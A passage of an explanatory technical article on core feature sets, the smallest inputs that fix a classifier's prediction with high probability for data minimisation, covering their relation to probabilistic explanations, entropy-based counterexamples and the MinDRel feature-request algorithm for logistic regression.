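# Core feature sets: the smallest subsets of inputs that fix a classifier's prediction with high probability, and how they are found

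## What a core feature set is

A classifier is a program that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns one label from a fixed list. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's job, location and income and return "approve" or "reject". Such a program normally needs a value for every feature. For many applicants, though, a few of the values are enough to determine the label, because the output would stay the same for all or almost all values of the other features. A core feature set is a group of features that determines the label in this way for one particular person, with at least a chosen probability.

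The idea comes from both data-protection law and research on explaining models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, a principle that lawyers call data minimisation. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Personalized Privacy Auditing and Optimization at Test Time*, applied this principle to predictions made by a trained model. They asked whether a person has to provide every input, and introduced the term "core feature set" for the inputs that are enough. Their revised version, *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023), keeps the definition. The research on explanations is older. Researchers wanted short explanations of a model's output, and at first they looked for features that guarantee the output whatever the values of the others.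 Such guarantees often take more features than a reader can use (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, cite the psychologist George Miller for a limit of about nine). Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, replaced the guarantee with a high probability, which allows shorter explanations. The two lines of work seem to have developed separately, since Tran and Fioretto's bibliography contains none of the explanation papers.

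### The definition

Most classifiers work in two steps. They first compute a number from the feature values $x$, the score $\tilde f(x)$, and then turn it into a label $f(x)$. With two labels, the usual rule is label 1 for a score of 0 or above and label 0 for anything lower. (With more labels there is one score per label, and the highest wins.)

Tran and Fioretto split the features into two groups. The public features $P$ are those whose values the operator of the model already has, say from an earlier transaction. The sensitive features $S$ are the rest. At any moment the person has revealed some of the sensitive features, the set $R$, and still withholds the others, the set $U = S \setminus R$. The revealed values are definite numbers, $x_R$. The operator does not have the withheld ones, so the definition treats them as random variables, $X_U$. The set $R$ is a core feature set if, for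 some label $\tilde y$,

$$\Pr\big(f(X_U, x_R) = \tilde y\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta .$$

If the features in $R$ keep the values the person gave and the withheld features vary according to their probability distribution, the classifier returns $\tilde y$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The public values are also inputs to $f$, but are omitted from the notation only because they never change. The failure probability $\delta$ is the largest allowed chance that the full input would get a different label, and the success level is $\tau = 1 - \delta$.

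The label $\tilde y$ is called the representative label. An algorithm that stops collecting features once it has a core feature set outputs $\tilde y$ instead of the full model's prediction. When $\delta > 0$, Tran and Fioretto use the label that is most probable given the features the person has revealed. When $\delta = 0$, they call the set pure, meaning that no values of the withheld features can change the label.

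The set of all sensitive features is always a core feature set, because knowing all of them determines the prediction, so the question is how small a core feature set can be. With two labels, $\delta$ must be below 0.5. Otherwise every subset would qualify, since one of the labels always has a probability of at least one half. Below 0.5, two labels can't both meet the condition, so $\tilde y$ is unique. The label $\tilde y$ represents the classifier's output, which may be wrong, so a core feature set reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

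### A loan with three features

Tran and Fioretto illustrate the definition with a toy loan model. Every feature is a number between −1 and 1, and the score is

$$\text{Job} - 0.5\,\text{Loc} + 0.5\,\text{Inc},$$

where Loc stands for location and Inc for income. The bank approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. Job is public; location and income are sensitive.

User A has Job = 1.0. Location and income can each pull the score down by at most 0.5, so it cannot fall below 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and 0 is still an approval. The empty set is therefore a pure core feature set for A, who needs to reveal nothing. (Only just: with Job = 0.99 the worst case would be a score of −0.01 and a rejection.)

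User B has Job = −0.9. Before B reveals anything, the score can range from −1.9 to 0.1, so both labels are possible. If B reveals Loc = 1.0, the score becomes −1.4 + 0.5 Inc, which is at most −0.9, so the bank rejects the application whatever the income. {Loc} is therefore a pure core feature set with "reject" as its representative label.

If B's location had been −1.0, asking for it alone would not have settled the decision. The score would be −0.4 + 0.5 Inc, which ranges from −0.9 to 0.1, and an income of 0.8 or more would still earn an approval, so the bank would have to ask for income too. For B, location is enough on its own only when it is above −0.8. Whether a set of features is core thus depends on their values, and two people assessed by the same model can need to disclose different features. In ordinary feature selection, the designer picks one list of features for everybody.

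### What the withheld features might be

A positive $\delta$ changes B's case considerably, but it requires an assumption about how the features are distributed, which A's case did not. Suppose location and income are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. With nothing revealed, B is approved only if Inc − Loc is at least 1.8. On a plot of the two features, this region is a small corner triangle with area 0.02 out of 4, or 0.5%. "Reject" therefore has probability 0.995, so the empty set is a core feature set for B at $\delta = 0.01$.

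If each feature is still uniform but income is always the negative of location, B is approved whenever Loc is −0.9 or lower, which happens 5% of the time. The probability of "reject" drops to 0.95, so the empty set no longer qualifies at $\delta = 0.01$. If B reveals that Loc = −1.0, the probability of "reject" is 0.9 when the features are independent. When income is the negative of location, it must be 1.0, so the score is 0.1 and approval is certain. The same classifier and revealed value can therefore give opposite most probable labels, depending on how the features are related.

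The definition therefore depends on the distribution of the withheld features as well as on $f$ and $\delta$. Much of the explanation literature, including work by Wäldchen and colleagues and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022), assumes that features are independent and uniformly distributed. The probability is then the share of all possible ways to fill in the missing values that keep the label. This is easy to state, but it gives combinations that never occur among real people the same weight as any others. That is a problem because, as *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) points out, models typically generalise reliably only to data from the distribution on which they were trained. The paper proposes explanations based on a model of the features' actual distribution, though its criterion is the classification in expectation, not a probability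 threshold.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes independent distributions, empirical distributions and general distributions, which have no restrictions. An empirical distribution is a finite dataset, so it can capture the real dependence between features. But conditioning on revealed values means keeping only the records that match them, and when many features are revealed, there may be one matching record or none. A single record gives every label a probability of 0 or 1, so a prediction can look certain only because there is too little data.

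Tran and Fioretto use training data to estimate the distribution of the withheld features conditional on the revealed and public ones. Conditioning suits disclosure because each revealed feature carries some information about those still withheld. However, any error in the estimated distribution carries over to the claimed probability of $1-\delta$.

Pure sets mostly avoid the problem. Tran and Fioretto's exact test for linear classifiers needs no distribution because it checks whether the label stays the same over the whole range from −1 to 1 for every withheld feature. This is slightly stricter than requiring a probability of 1. In the tied example, Loc = −1.0 makes approval certain, but the test would not accept {Loc} as pure because the range still includes low incomes that would lead to a rejection.

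### Disclosure and explanation

The same kind of inequality comes up in two situations, which differ in what the algorithm knows at the start. In disclosure, the bank starts with only the public values and learns a sensitive value by asking for it. The algorithm has to choose which feature to request before seeing its value, and a disclosed value can't be taken back. Tran and Fioretto's algorithm, MinDRel, requests one feature at a time. They compare it with an "optimal" baseline that tries all $2^{|S|}$ subsets of the sensitive features and keeps the smallest pure one. The baseline needs every sensitive value in advance, which defeats the purpose of limiting disclosure, so it is useful only for comparison.

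In explanation, the algorithm has the whole input $x$ and the model's prediction $f(x)$, and someone wants a short reason for that prediction. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who asks why her application failed and wants a reason at the 0.95 level. The answer would be a few features of her profile such that the bank would also reject 95% of applicants who share them. Because the algorithm has every feature value, it can try subsets in any order and revise its choice. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) found that earlier logic-based work on explanation assumed complete inputs, and extended it to inputs with missing values.

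Stated formally, a probabilistic sufficient reason for $x$ is a set $R$ with

$$\Pr_{z}\big(f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, z_R = x_R\big) \ \ge\ \tau ,$$

where $z$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on $R$. Wäldchen and colleagues called this a δ-relevant set, and Bassan and colleagues use essentially the same formula.

Tran and Fioretto use $\delta$ for the probability of failure, so a smaller value is stricter. Most of the explanation papers use $\delta$ for the required probability of success, so a "0.95-sufficient reason" corresponds to $\delta = 0.05$ in the disclosure setting. From here on, $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $\tau = 1-\delta$ is the probability of success, whatever letters the original papers use.

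In an example from Izza and colleagues, requiring a high probability instead of a guarantee reduces the set from two features to one. A decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of tests, each chosen by the result of the last) uses three features and labels the input (4, 4, 2) positive. Fixing the first and third features guarantees that label. Fixing only the third leaves 16 possible combinations of the other two, and the tree labels 15 of them positive. That proportion is about 0.94, so the third feature alone is enough at $\tau = 0.93$.

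The important difference between the two definitions is that a sufficient reason must preserve $f(x)$, the label the model gives to this input, while a core feature set may fix any label. A core feature set can't require $f(x)$ because, during disclosure, nobody has computed it yet.

User B has a location of −1.0 and an income of 1.0, and the two features are again independent and uniform. The full score is −0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the model approves B. At $\delta = 0.01$, though, the empty set is a core feature set with the representative label "reject". A bank that used the empty set to decide would reject an applicant whom its full model approves. The empty set is not a sufficient reason for the approval, because "approve" has probability 0.005 with nothing fixed and 0.1 with either feature fixed, and it reaches 0.99 only when both are fixed. The smallest probabilistic sufficient reason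 for B therefore contains both features.

Given the same distribution, public values and $\tau$, every probabilistic sufficient reason is also a core feature set, with $\tilde y = f(x)$. The labels $\tilde y$ and $f(x)$ also agree for any pure set, because no withheld values can change the label, including the person's actual ones.

When $\delta$ is above 0, the definition limits how often cases like B's occur. If the assumed distribution is right, the full model would give a different label to at most a fraction $\delta$ of the people who share the same public and revealed values. This limit applies to the group as a whole, and the mistakes all affect members whose withheld values are unusual for it. Tran and Fioretto list the unequal effects of data minimisation on different people as an open question.

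### Three meanings of "minimal"

The full set of features always qualifies, so qualifying sets are judged by their size. Izza and colleagues define three kinds of minimality. A qualifying set is smallest if no other qualifying set has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets qualifies. It is locally minimal if removing any single feature leaves a set that does not qualify. Every smallest set is subset-minimal and every subset-minimal set is locally minimal, but neither statement holds in reverse.

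*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a three-feature decision tree where the first two notions differ. For one input and $\tau = 0.7$, the probabilities of keeping the label are as follows.

| Features fixed | Probability | At τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | qualifies |
| 1, 3 | 0.80 | qualifies |
| 2, 3 | 0.75 | qualifies |
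| 1, 2 | 0.75 | qualifies, subset-minimal |
| 3 | 0.70 | qualifies, smallest |
| 1 | 0.60 | fails |
| 2 | 0.5625 | fails |

The set {1, 2} needs both of its features to fix the prediction with high probability, but feature 3 is enough by itself. A procedure that starts with all three features and drops them one by one ends at {1, 2} if it drops feature 3 first, and at {3} if it drops feature 1 first.

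A locally minimal set need not be subset-minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree over three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of the features are 1. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1), whose label is 1, and $\tau = 5/8$. Withholding any one feature leaves two possible inputs, one with each label, so the probability is 1/2 and the remaining set fails. Withholding all three leaves eight possible inputs, five of them with label 1, so the empty set qualifies. The full set is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

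This happens because monotonicity fails when $\delta$ is above 0, meaning that fixing one more feature can lower the probability of the label. Adding features to a pure set leaves it pure, so checking one removal at a time is enough to establish that a pure set is subset-minimal. For probabilistic sets, the distinction between locally minimal and subset-minimal may matter less than the example suggests. Izza and colleagues cite experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that the two notions always coincide for linear models with independent binary features.

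The proof concerns reasons that preserve $f(x)$, however, and the theorem fails for core feature sets because they can fix a different label. Suppose a linear model approves only if ten yes-or-no answers are all "yes" (it counts the "yes" answers and requires a total of 10), and an applicant would answer "yes" to everything. With "yes" and "no" equally likely for each answer and $\delta = 0.01$, all ten answers together fix "approve". Fixing only nine of them leaves the two labels equally likely, but when none are fixed, "reject" has probability 1023/1024, so the empty set qualifies with the opposite label.

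Smallest sets are computationally hard to find even for decision trees with a known input, which is one reason researchers settle for locally minimal ones. Disclosure makes the problem harder because the smallest set depends on values that have not yet been disclosed. Suppose the bank first asks the original user B, whose location is 1.0, for the income, and the answer is 0.9. The score is now −0.45 − 0.5 Loc, which could still reach 0.05, so the bank has to ask for the location as well. The location determines the prediction even without the income, so the bank did not need to ask for the income.

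## How releasing features changes the entropy of the prediction

The order in which a bank asks for features can change how many it needs, so an algorithm that picks the next request has to measure how uncertain the prediction still is. Tran and Fioretto measure this with Shannon entropy and support the choice with two propositions. Proposition 1, which links low entropy to core feature sets, is correct. Proposition 2, that revealing more features never raises the entropy, is true on average over the values a person might reveal but false for some of them.

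### Entropy and the failure probability

Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is. For a random variable $Z$ with a finite list of possible values,

$$H[Z] = -\sum_z \Pr(Z=z)\,\log_2 \Pr(Z=z),$$

where values with probability 0 contribute nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and $L$ equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 L$ bits, the most that $L$ outcomes can have.

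For a core feature set, the prediction entropy is the entropy of the label $f(X_U, x_R)$, where the revealed values $x_R$ are fixed and the withheld values $X_U$ are random. The classifier is deterministic, so all of this entropy comes from the withheld features, and it is 0 once the person has revealed everything.

With two labels, the entropy depends on a single number. If one label has probability $p$, the entropy is

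$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This function is 0 at $p=0$, rises to 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $p=1$. It is symmetric, so $h(p)=h(1-p)$.

According to Proposition 1, the prediction entropy of a core feature set with $\delta$ below 0.5 is at most $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is some decreasing function with $\varepsilon(1)=0$. Tran and Fioretto prove this for two labels, and their proof shows that $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ can be the binary entropy $h(\delta)$. If the representative label has probability $q$, the prediction entropy is $h(q)$, and $q \ge 1-\delta > 0.5$ by the definition of a core feature set. The slope of $h$ at $q$ is $\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is negative when $q$ is above 0.5, so $h$ is decreasing there. Therefore $h(q) \le h(1-\delta) = h(\delta)$.

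The bound is 0.469 bits at $\delta = 0.1$, 0.286 at 0.05, and 0.081 at 0.01. It falls more slowly than the failure probability $\delta$. When $\delta$ falls by a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of less than six. For a pure set the bound is 0.

The proposition shows only that a core set implies low entropy, but with two labels the converse also holds. Suppose the entropy is at most $h(\delta)$, and let $p$ be the probability of the less likely label, which can't exceed 0.5. Since $h$ increases between 0 and 0.5, $h(p)\le h(\delta)$ implies $p \le \delta$. The other label then has probability at least $1-\delta$, so the revealed features are a core feature set. For a two-label classifier, having a label with probability at least 0.9 is therefore equivalent to having entropy of at most 0.469 bits.

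### More than two labels

As Tran and Fioretto write, the proof extends to more than two labels by a similar process, but the bound gets larger because the remaining probability can be spread over several labels. For example, the label probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have an entropy of 0.569 bits, which is above $h(0.1)$.

The general bound is a case of Fano's inequality, and *Information Theory* derives it by splitting the uncertainty into two questions. Suppose someone guesses the label $\tilde y$ and is wrong with probability $p$. Finding out whether the guess is right resolves $h(p)$ bits. If it is wrong, $L-1$ labels remain, with at most $\log_2(L-1)$ bits of uncertainty between them, but this happens only with probability $p$. So

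$$H \le h(p) + p\log_2(L-1).$$

The two sides are equal when the probability of error is spread evenly over the other labels (Xie, lecture slides). The right-hand side increases with $p$ for $p$ between 0 and 0.5, and a core feature set has $p\le\delta$, so the entropy of the prediction is at most $h(\delta)+\delta\log_2(L-1)$. This bound still shrinks to 0 as $\delta$ does, so Proposition 1 holds for any number of labels.

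| δ | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.569 | 0.627 | 0.786 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.336 | 0.366 | 0.445 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.112 |

A limit on entropy is equivalent to a threshold on the top probability when there are two labels, but not when there are three or more. Brom and Weigang (2026) proved this in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, which studies AI models that return a probability for each option a caller supplies. One of these models reports both the top probability and an entropy-based score as measures of confidence. Their example compares the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which have an entropy of 1.37 bits, with (0.59, 0.41, 0), which have 0.98 bits. The second list has lower entropy even though its top label is less certain. At $\delta=0.4$, a core feature set must give the predicted label a probability of at least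 0.6, so only the first list qualifies. Any entropy limit loose enough to accept the first list would also accept the second.

Entropy depends on how the probability is divided among all the labels, while the definition of a core feature set depends only on the probability of the top one. Ruling out the third label can lower the entropy even when it brings the other two closer together. A $\delta$ of 0.4 is looser than most applications would want, but the same reversal occurs at 0.1, where the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) qualify with an entropy of 0.569 bits and (0.89, 0.11, 0) fail with 0.5 bits.

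Part of the converse still holds. For any number of labels, if $\delta$ is below 0.5 and the entropy is at most $h(\delta)$, the feature set is core. To see why, suppose the set is not core, so the top label has probability $q$ below $1-\delta$.

- If $q$ is at least 0.5, finding out whether the top label is the right one already resolves $h(q)$ bits, which is more than $h(\delta)$.
- If $q$ is below 0.5, two independent draws of the label agree with probability at most $q$. Xie gives a theorem that they agree with probability at least $2^{-H}$, so $H$ must be above 1 bit, and $h(\delta)$ is below 1 bit.

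With three labels and $\delta=0.1$, a set is therefore core if the entropy is at most 0.469 bits, and not core if the entropy is above 0.569 bits. Between these values, the entropy alone doesn't determine whether the set is core. With ten labels, this range extends to 0.786 bits.

MinDRel's stopping test uses the label probabilities themselves, so this problem can't make it stop wrongly. When there are several labels, Tran and Fioretto estimate these probabilities by drawing random scores and counting how often each label scores highest. But the algorithm still uses entropy to choose the next feature, so it may pick one that rules out an unlikely label over one that would bring the leading label's probability closer to $1-\delta$. It would then have to request extra features.

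### Why the average entropy cannot rise

Proposition 2 compares a set of revealed features $R$ with a larger set $R'$ that contains it. With $U'$ for the features still withheld after $R'$, it states that

$$H\big[f(X_U, x_R)\big] \ \ge\ H\big[f(X_{U'}, x_{R'})\big].$$

The proof is one sentence in both the May 2023 and conference versions. It relies on a theorem that Tran and Fioretto call "information never hurts", usually written $H(Y\mid X)\le H(Y)$.

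The left-hand side of that theorem is an average. Conditional entropy, as Soch (2020), in *Definition*, defines it, is

$$H(Y\mid X)=\sum_x p(x)\,H(Y\mid X=x),$$

the entropy of $Y$ at each value of $X$, weighted by how likely that value is. The theorem also holds when some information is already available: CUHK's *Some Useful Information Inequalities*, lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, includes the form $H(Y\mid X,Z)\le H(Y\mid Z)$. For a person who has revealed $x_R$ and is about to reveal feature $j$, the theorem gives

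$$\sum_v \Pr(X_j=v\mid x_R)\; H\big[f \mid x_R, X_j=v\big] \ \le\ H\big[f\mid x_R\big].$$

The proof in MIT lecture notes uses the concavity of entropy. Suppose there are two labels, and label 1 has probability $p$ before the person answers. Each possible answer $v$ would change this probability to $p_v$, and $p$ is the average of the $p_v$, weighted by how likely each answer is. The curve of $h$ bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. The average of the values $h(p_v)$, with the same weights, is therefore at most $h(p)$.

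This argument limits only the average. A single $p_v$ can be much closer to 0.5 than $p$ was if other answers make up for it. The inequality therefore need not hold for one particular value of $X$, a question the MIT notes raise right after the proof.

### A two-feature counterexample

Suppose the classifier $f = X_1 \text{ AND } X_2$ takes two independent binary features, where $X_1$ is 1 with probability 0.1 and $X_2$ is 1 with probability 0.5. With neither feature revealed, the label is 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

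| Revealed | Chance of this answer | Probability of label 0 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 0.95 | 0.286 |
| X₁ = 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.469 |

If a person reveals that $X_1 = 1$, the label depends entirely on the coin, and the entropy rises from 0.286 bits to 1 bit. This contradicts Proposition 2, which would require 0.286 to be at least 1. The average entropy still falls, consistent with the theorem, to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits. Asking for $X_2$ instead lowers the average to 0.234 bits, though one of the two answers again raises the entropy.

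The same thing happens in the loan example from the previous section. For user B, with location −1.0 and income 1.0, revealing the location lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.995 to 0.9, which raises the entropy from 0.045 to 0.469 bits. Revealing the income as well lowers the entropy to 0. In both examples the features are independent and a linear classifier can make the decision, so the entropy can rise even without correlated features or a complicated model.

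*George and the NIE* (2007), a blog post about a US intelligence report on Iran, presents an argument with the same flaw. George starts out assigning a probability $p$ above 0.5 to Iran having an active nuclear weapons programme. He reasons that evidence cannot raise entropy and that a lower $p$ would raise it, so the report must have made the programme at least as likely as before. His argument doesn't depend on what the report concluded, so he would reach the same conclusion from a report that found no programme.

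The conference version of Tran and Fioretto's paper adds a warning that disclosing more features need not make predictions more accurate for a specific individual. This does not correct Proposition 2, which is about how uncertain the model's label is, not whether the label matches the true outcome. Replacing the particular values $x_{R'}$ with the average would correct the proposition.

### How a core feature set stops being one

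With two labels, a set is not core if the entropy is above $h(\delta)$, so releasing another feature can raise the entropy enough that a core set stops being core. In the AND example with $\delta=0.05$, the empty set is core because label 0 has probability 0.95. For a person with $X_1=1$, the set $\{X_1\}$ is not core at any $\delta$ below 0.5, but releasing both features gives a core set again. Bassan and colleagues describe the same non-monotonicity in explanations of a single input, and prove that it disappears when the guarantee is averaged over all inputs.

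How often a core feature set fails in this way depends on how serious the failure is. Averaged over the possible answers to the next request, the probability that $\tilde y$ is wrong is the same as before, so it is at most $\delta$. The answers that make $\tilde y$ no better than a coin toss can therefore have a total probability of at most $2\delta$. The AND example reaches this limit, since $X_1=1$ has probability 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Smaller failures can be much more common. Revealing $X_2$ raises the chance of error to 0.1 for half of all people, which is too high for a core feature set at $\delta=0.05$.

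An odd consequence for privacy is that holding more data about a person can lead a bank to request more. At $\delta=0.05$, a bank that does not have $X_1$ can output label 0 without requesting any features. If it already has $X_1=1$ on file as a public feature, it must ask for $X_2$. In return, the person gets a decision based on both features. Half of the people with $X_1=1$ have label 1, and the bank with less data would have given them label 0.

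Pure sets never have this problem, since they stay pure when features are added. The average theorem gives nearly the same result. When the entropy is 0, its average after the next answer must also be 0, and since entropy is never negative, it is 0 for every answer with positive probability.

### What a search can rely on

MinDRel chooses its next request by the expected entropy, averaged over the answers the person might give, and releasing a feature never raises this average. In the AND example with $\delta=0.01$, the empty set does not qualify as a core feature set, so the algorithm must request a feature. It requests $X_1$ because the expected entropy would be 0.1 bits after $X_1$ and 0.234 bits after $X_2$. This settles the label for nine people in ten, but the tenth person's label becomes more uncertain than before, and they have to reveal $X_2$ too. The average is 1.1 requests per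 person, compared with 1.5 if the algorithm had started with $X_2$.

MinDRel tests the current set after every answer and returns the first one that passes, so its stopping rule does not rely on any assumption about larger or smaller sets. It always finishes, because the full set of sensitive features is core.

Tran and Fioretto also use Proposition 2 to argue that a larger $\delta$ means fewer disclosures. This conclusion holds even without the proposition. A set that is core at one $\delta$ is core at every larger $\delta$, so the smallest core feature set can't grow as $\delta$ increases. MinDRel also chooses features without using $\delta$, so apart from differences in its random samples, a run with a larger $\delta$ requests features in the same order and stops no later.

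When $\delta$ is above 0, adding a feature to a core feature set can produce a set that is no longer core, so several shortcuts can fail. One is to collect an extra feature "to be safe" after reaching a core feature set and assume that the $1-\delta$ guarantee still applies to this person. Another is to fix an order of features and search for the shortest qualifying list by repeated halving. For a person with $X_1=X_2=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the lists of length 0 and 2 qualify, but the list of length 1 does not. A halving search that tests length 1 first would conclude that length 0 also fails, and would return both features when none were necessary.

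Deleting features one at a time fails on the same person because neither feature qualifies alone, so the procedure keeps both and never tests the empty set, which does qualify. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a single input, this procedure does not always find a subset-minimal explanation.

An exhaustive search could save time by discarding every subset of a set that has failed. This shortcut could discard the smallest core feature set when $\delta$ is above 0, but it would be valid for the "optimal" baseline in Tran and Fioretto's experiments, which searches only for pure sets.

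## Logistic regression: asking for one feature at a time

Logistic regression is a classifier that computes a score by multiplying each feature value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $\theta_i$ and adding up the results. (A constant term counts as the weight of a public feature that always equals 1.) The loan model from the first section has this form, with weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.5. Logistic regression converts the score into an estimated probability that the true label is 1, and it switches from label 0 to label 1 when this estimate reaches one half, which happens at a score of 0. This estimate differs from the probability in the definition of a core feature set, which is about the label the model predicts. A bank that has every feature of an applicant may estimate a 0.6 chance that she will repay, but it knows for certain which label its model gives her.

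Earlier work on data minimisation looked for features that a model didn't need for anyone. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2021) proposed giving every person the same value for one feature and counting how many predictions change. This gives one result per feature for the whole population. If using the same location for everyone changes the decision for one applicant in twenty, the audit counts location as necessary at the 5% level, and the bank still asks all twenty applicants for it. MinDRel, which Tran and Fioretto called "Personalized feature release" in their first version, instead determines for each person when to stop asking for more features.

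### The procedure

For a linear classifier with two labels, MinDRel works as follows.

1. Use the training data to estimate the mean $\mu$ of every feature and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
2. Start with no sensitive features revealed, so $R$ is empty.
3. Test whether $R$ is a core feature set. If it is, stop and output the representative label.
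4. If it is not, work out for each withheld feature how uncertain the label would be, on average, after the person revealed it.
5. Ask for the feature that would leave the least uncertainty, add it to $R$, and go back to step 3.

Tran and Fioretto treat the training data as public. If the data are private, they suggest estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with existing differentially private methods, which add noise to hide any one person's contribution.

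When $\delta$ is above 0, the test in step 3 needs the distribution of the withheld features given the revealed ones, and step 4 always needs it. To get this distribution cheaply, Tran and Fioretto assume that all the features together follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. Given the revealed values, the withheld features then also have a normal distribution, with mean and covariance

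$$\mu_{U\mid R}=\mu_U+\Sigma_{UR}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}(x_R-\mu_R),\qquad
\Sigma_{U\mid R}=\Sigma_{UU}-\Sigma_{UR}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\Sigma_{RU}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{UR}$ is the part of $\Sigma$ with a row for each withheld feature and a column for each revealed one, counting public features as revealed. The formula for the mean updates the expected values of the withheld features. For example, if income tends to rise with age, an above-average age raises the expected income. The formula for the covariance reduces the uncertainty by an amount that depends on which features the person has revealed, but not on their values $x_R$.

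### Two tests for when to stop

The test for a pure core feature set uses only the limits of the features. Each withheld feature lies between −1 and 1, so it can move the score by at most $|\theta_i|$ in either direction. The score must therefore lie between the two values

$$\theta_P\cdot x_P+\theta_R\cdot x_R\ \pm\ \sum_{i\in U}|\theta_i| .$$

If both values are 0 or above, the label is certain to be 1, and if both are below 0, it is certain to be 0. Otherwise the set is not pure. The calculation goes through the features once, so it takes time proportional to $|P|+|S|$, the total number of features. Trying every combination of extreme values would take $2^{|U|}$ steps.

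The guarantee covers only applicants whose features lie within the limits. If an operator scales each feature by the lowest and highest values in the training data, a new applicant who earns more than anyone in those data is not covered, because her scaled income is above 1. Very wide limits can make the test use more features than necessary. If one person in the data earned a hundred times the typical income, almost everyone's scaled income is close to −1, but the test still allows for an income of 1.

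For $\delta$ above 0, the test uses the normal distribution. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal, so the score has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, where

$$m=\theta_P\cdot x_P+\theta_R\cdot x_R+\theta_U\cdot\mu_{U\mid R},\qquad s^2=\theta_U^{\top}\,\Sigma_{U\mid R}\,\theta_U .$$

The label is 1 with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. The revealed features are therefore a core feature set exactly when

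$$\frac{|m|}{s}\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

and the representative label is 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. In other words, the expected score has to be far enough from 0, measured in standard deviations. The required distance is 1.28 at $\delta=0.1$, 1.64 at 0.05 and 2.33 at 0.01.

In the loan example, user B has a Job value of −0.9. Suppose location and income are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Before B reveals either feature, the expected score is $m=-0.9$. The variance of the score is $0.5^2\times0.25+0.5^2\times0.25=0.125$, so $s=0.354$. The ratio $|m|/s$ is 2.55, and "reject" has probability 0.9945. At $\delta=0.01$, MinDRel therefore rejects B without asking for either feature.

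At $\delta=0.005$ the required ratio is 2.58, so MinDRel has to request a feature. Location and income are equally useful here, so suppose it requests location. If location is 1.0, the expected score is −1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.25 from income alone. The ratio is 5.6, so MinDRel stops. If location is −1.0, the expected score is −0.4, the ratio is 1.6, and "reject" has a probability of only 0.945, so MinDRel requests income too.

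The normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so this test doesn't use the bounds that the pure test relies on. With a variance of 0.25, it gives each feature an almost 5% probability of lying outside the range from −1 to 1. User A, whose Job value is 1.0, will be approved for any permitted values of location and income. But the Gaussian test gives "approve" a probability of 0.998, so at $\delta=0.001$ A would have to provide another feature even though it cannot change the prediction. Running the range test first would prevent this.

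The Gaussian estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose that location and income are uniform between −1 and 1, as in the first section, and that the bank has correctly estimated their mean and variance as 0 and 1/3. Before B reveals anything, the true probability of "reject" is 0.995, but the Gaussian estimate is 0.986, so at $\delta=0.01$ B has to reveal a feature that could have stayed private. If B then reveals a location of −1.0, the true probability is 0.9 and the Gaussian estimate is 0.917. At $\delta=0.09$, location alone would pass the test even though it is not a core feature set.

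### Choosing the next feature

To compare the withheld features, MinDRel gives each one a score, the negative of the expected entropy:

$$F(X_j)=-\,\mathbb E_{z}\Big[H\big[f(X_{U\setminus\{j\}},\,X_j=z,\,x_R)\big]\Big].$$

The value $z$ is an answer the person might give. MinDRel draws possible answers from the normal distribution of $X_j$ given the values it already has, and Tran and Fioretto used 100 draws. For each draw, it recalculates $m$ and $s$ as if the person had given that answer, finds the probability of each label from $\Phi(m/s)$, and computes the entropy. It then averages the entropies and asks for the feature with the highest $F$. The average is needed because the answer is unknown before asking, and a particular answer may raise the entropy, as the previous section showed.

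For a linear classifier with two labels, the choice comes down to a much simpler rule. Before the person answers, the score has variance $s^2$. Whatever the answer is, revealing feature $j$ reduces this variance by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde f,\,X_j\mid x_R)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j\mid x_R)} ,$$

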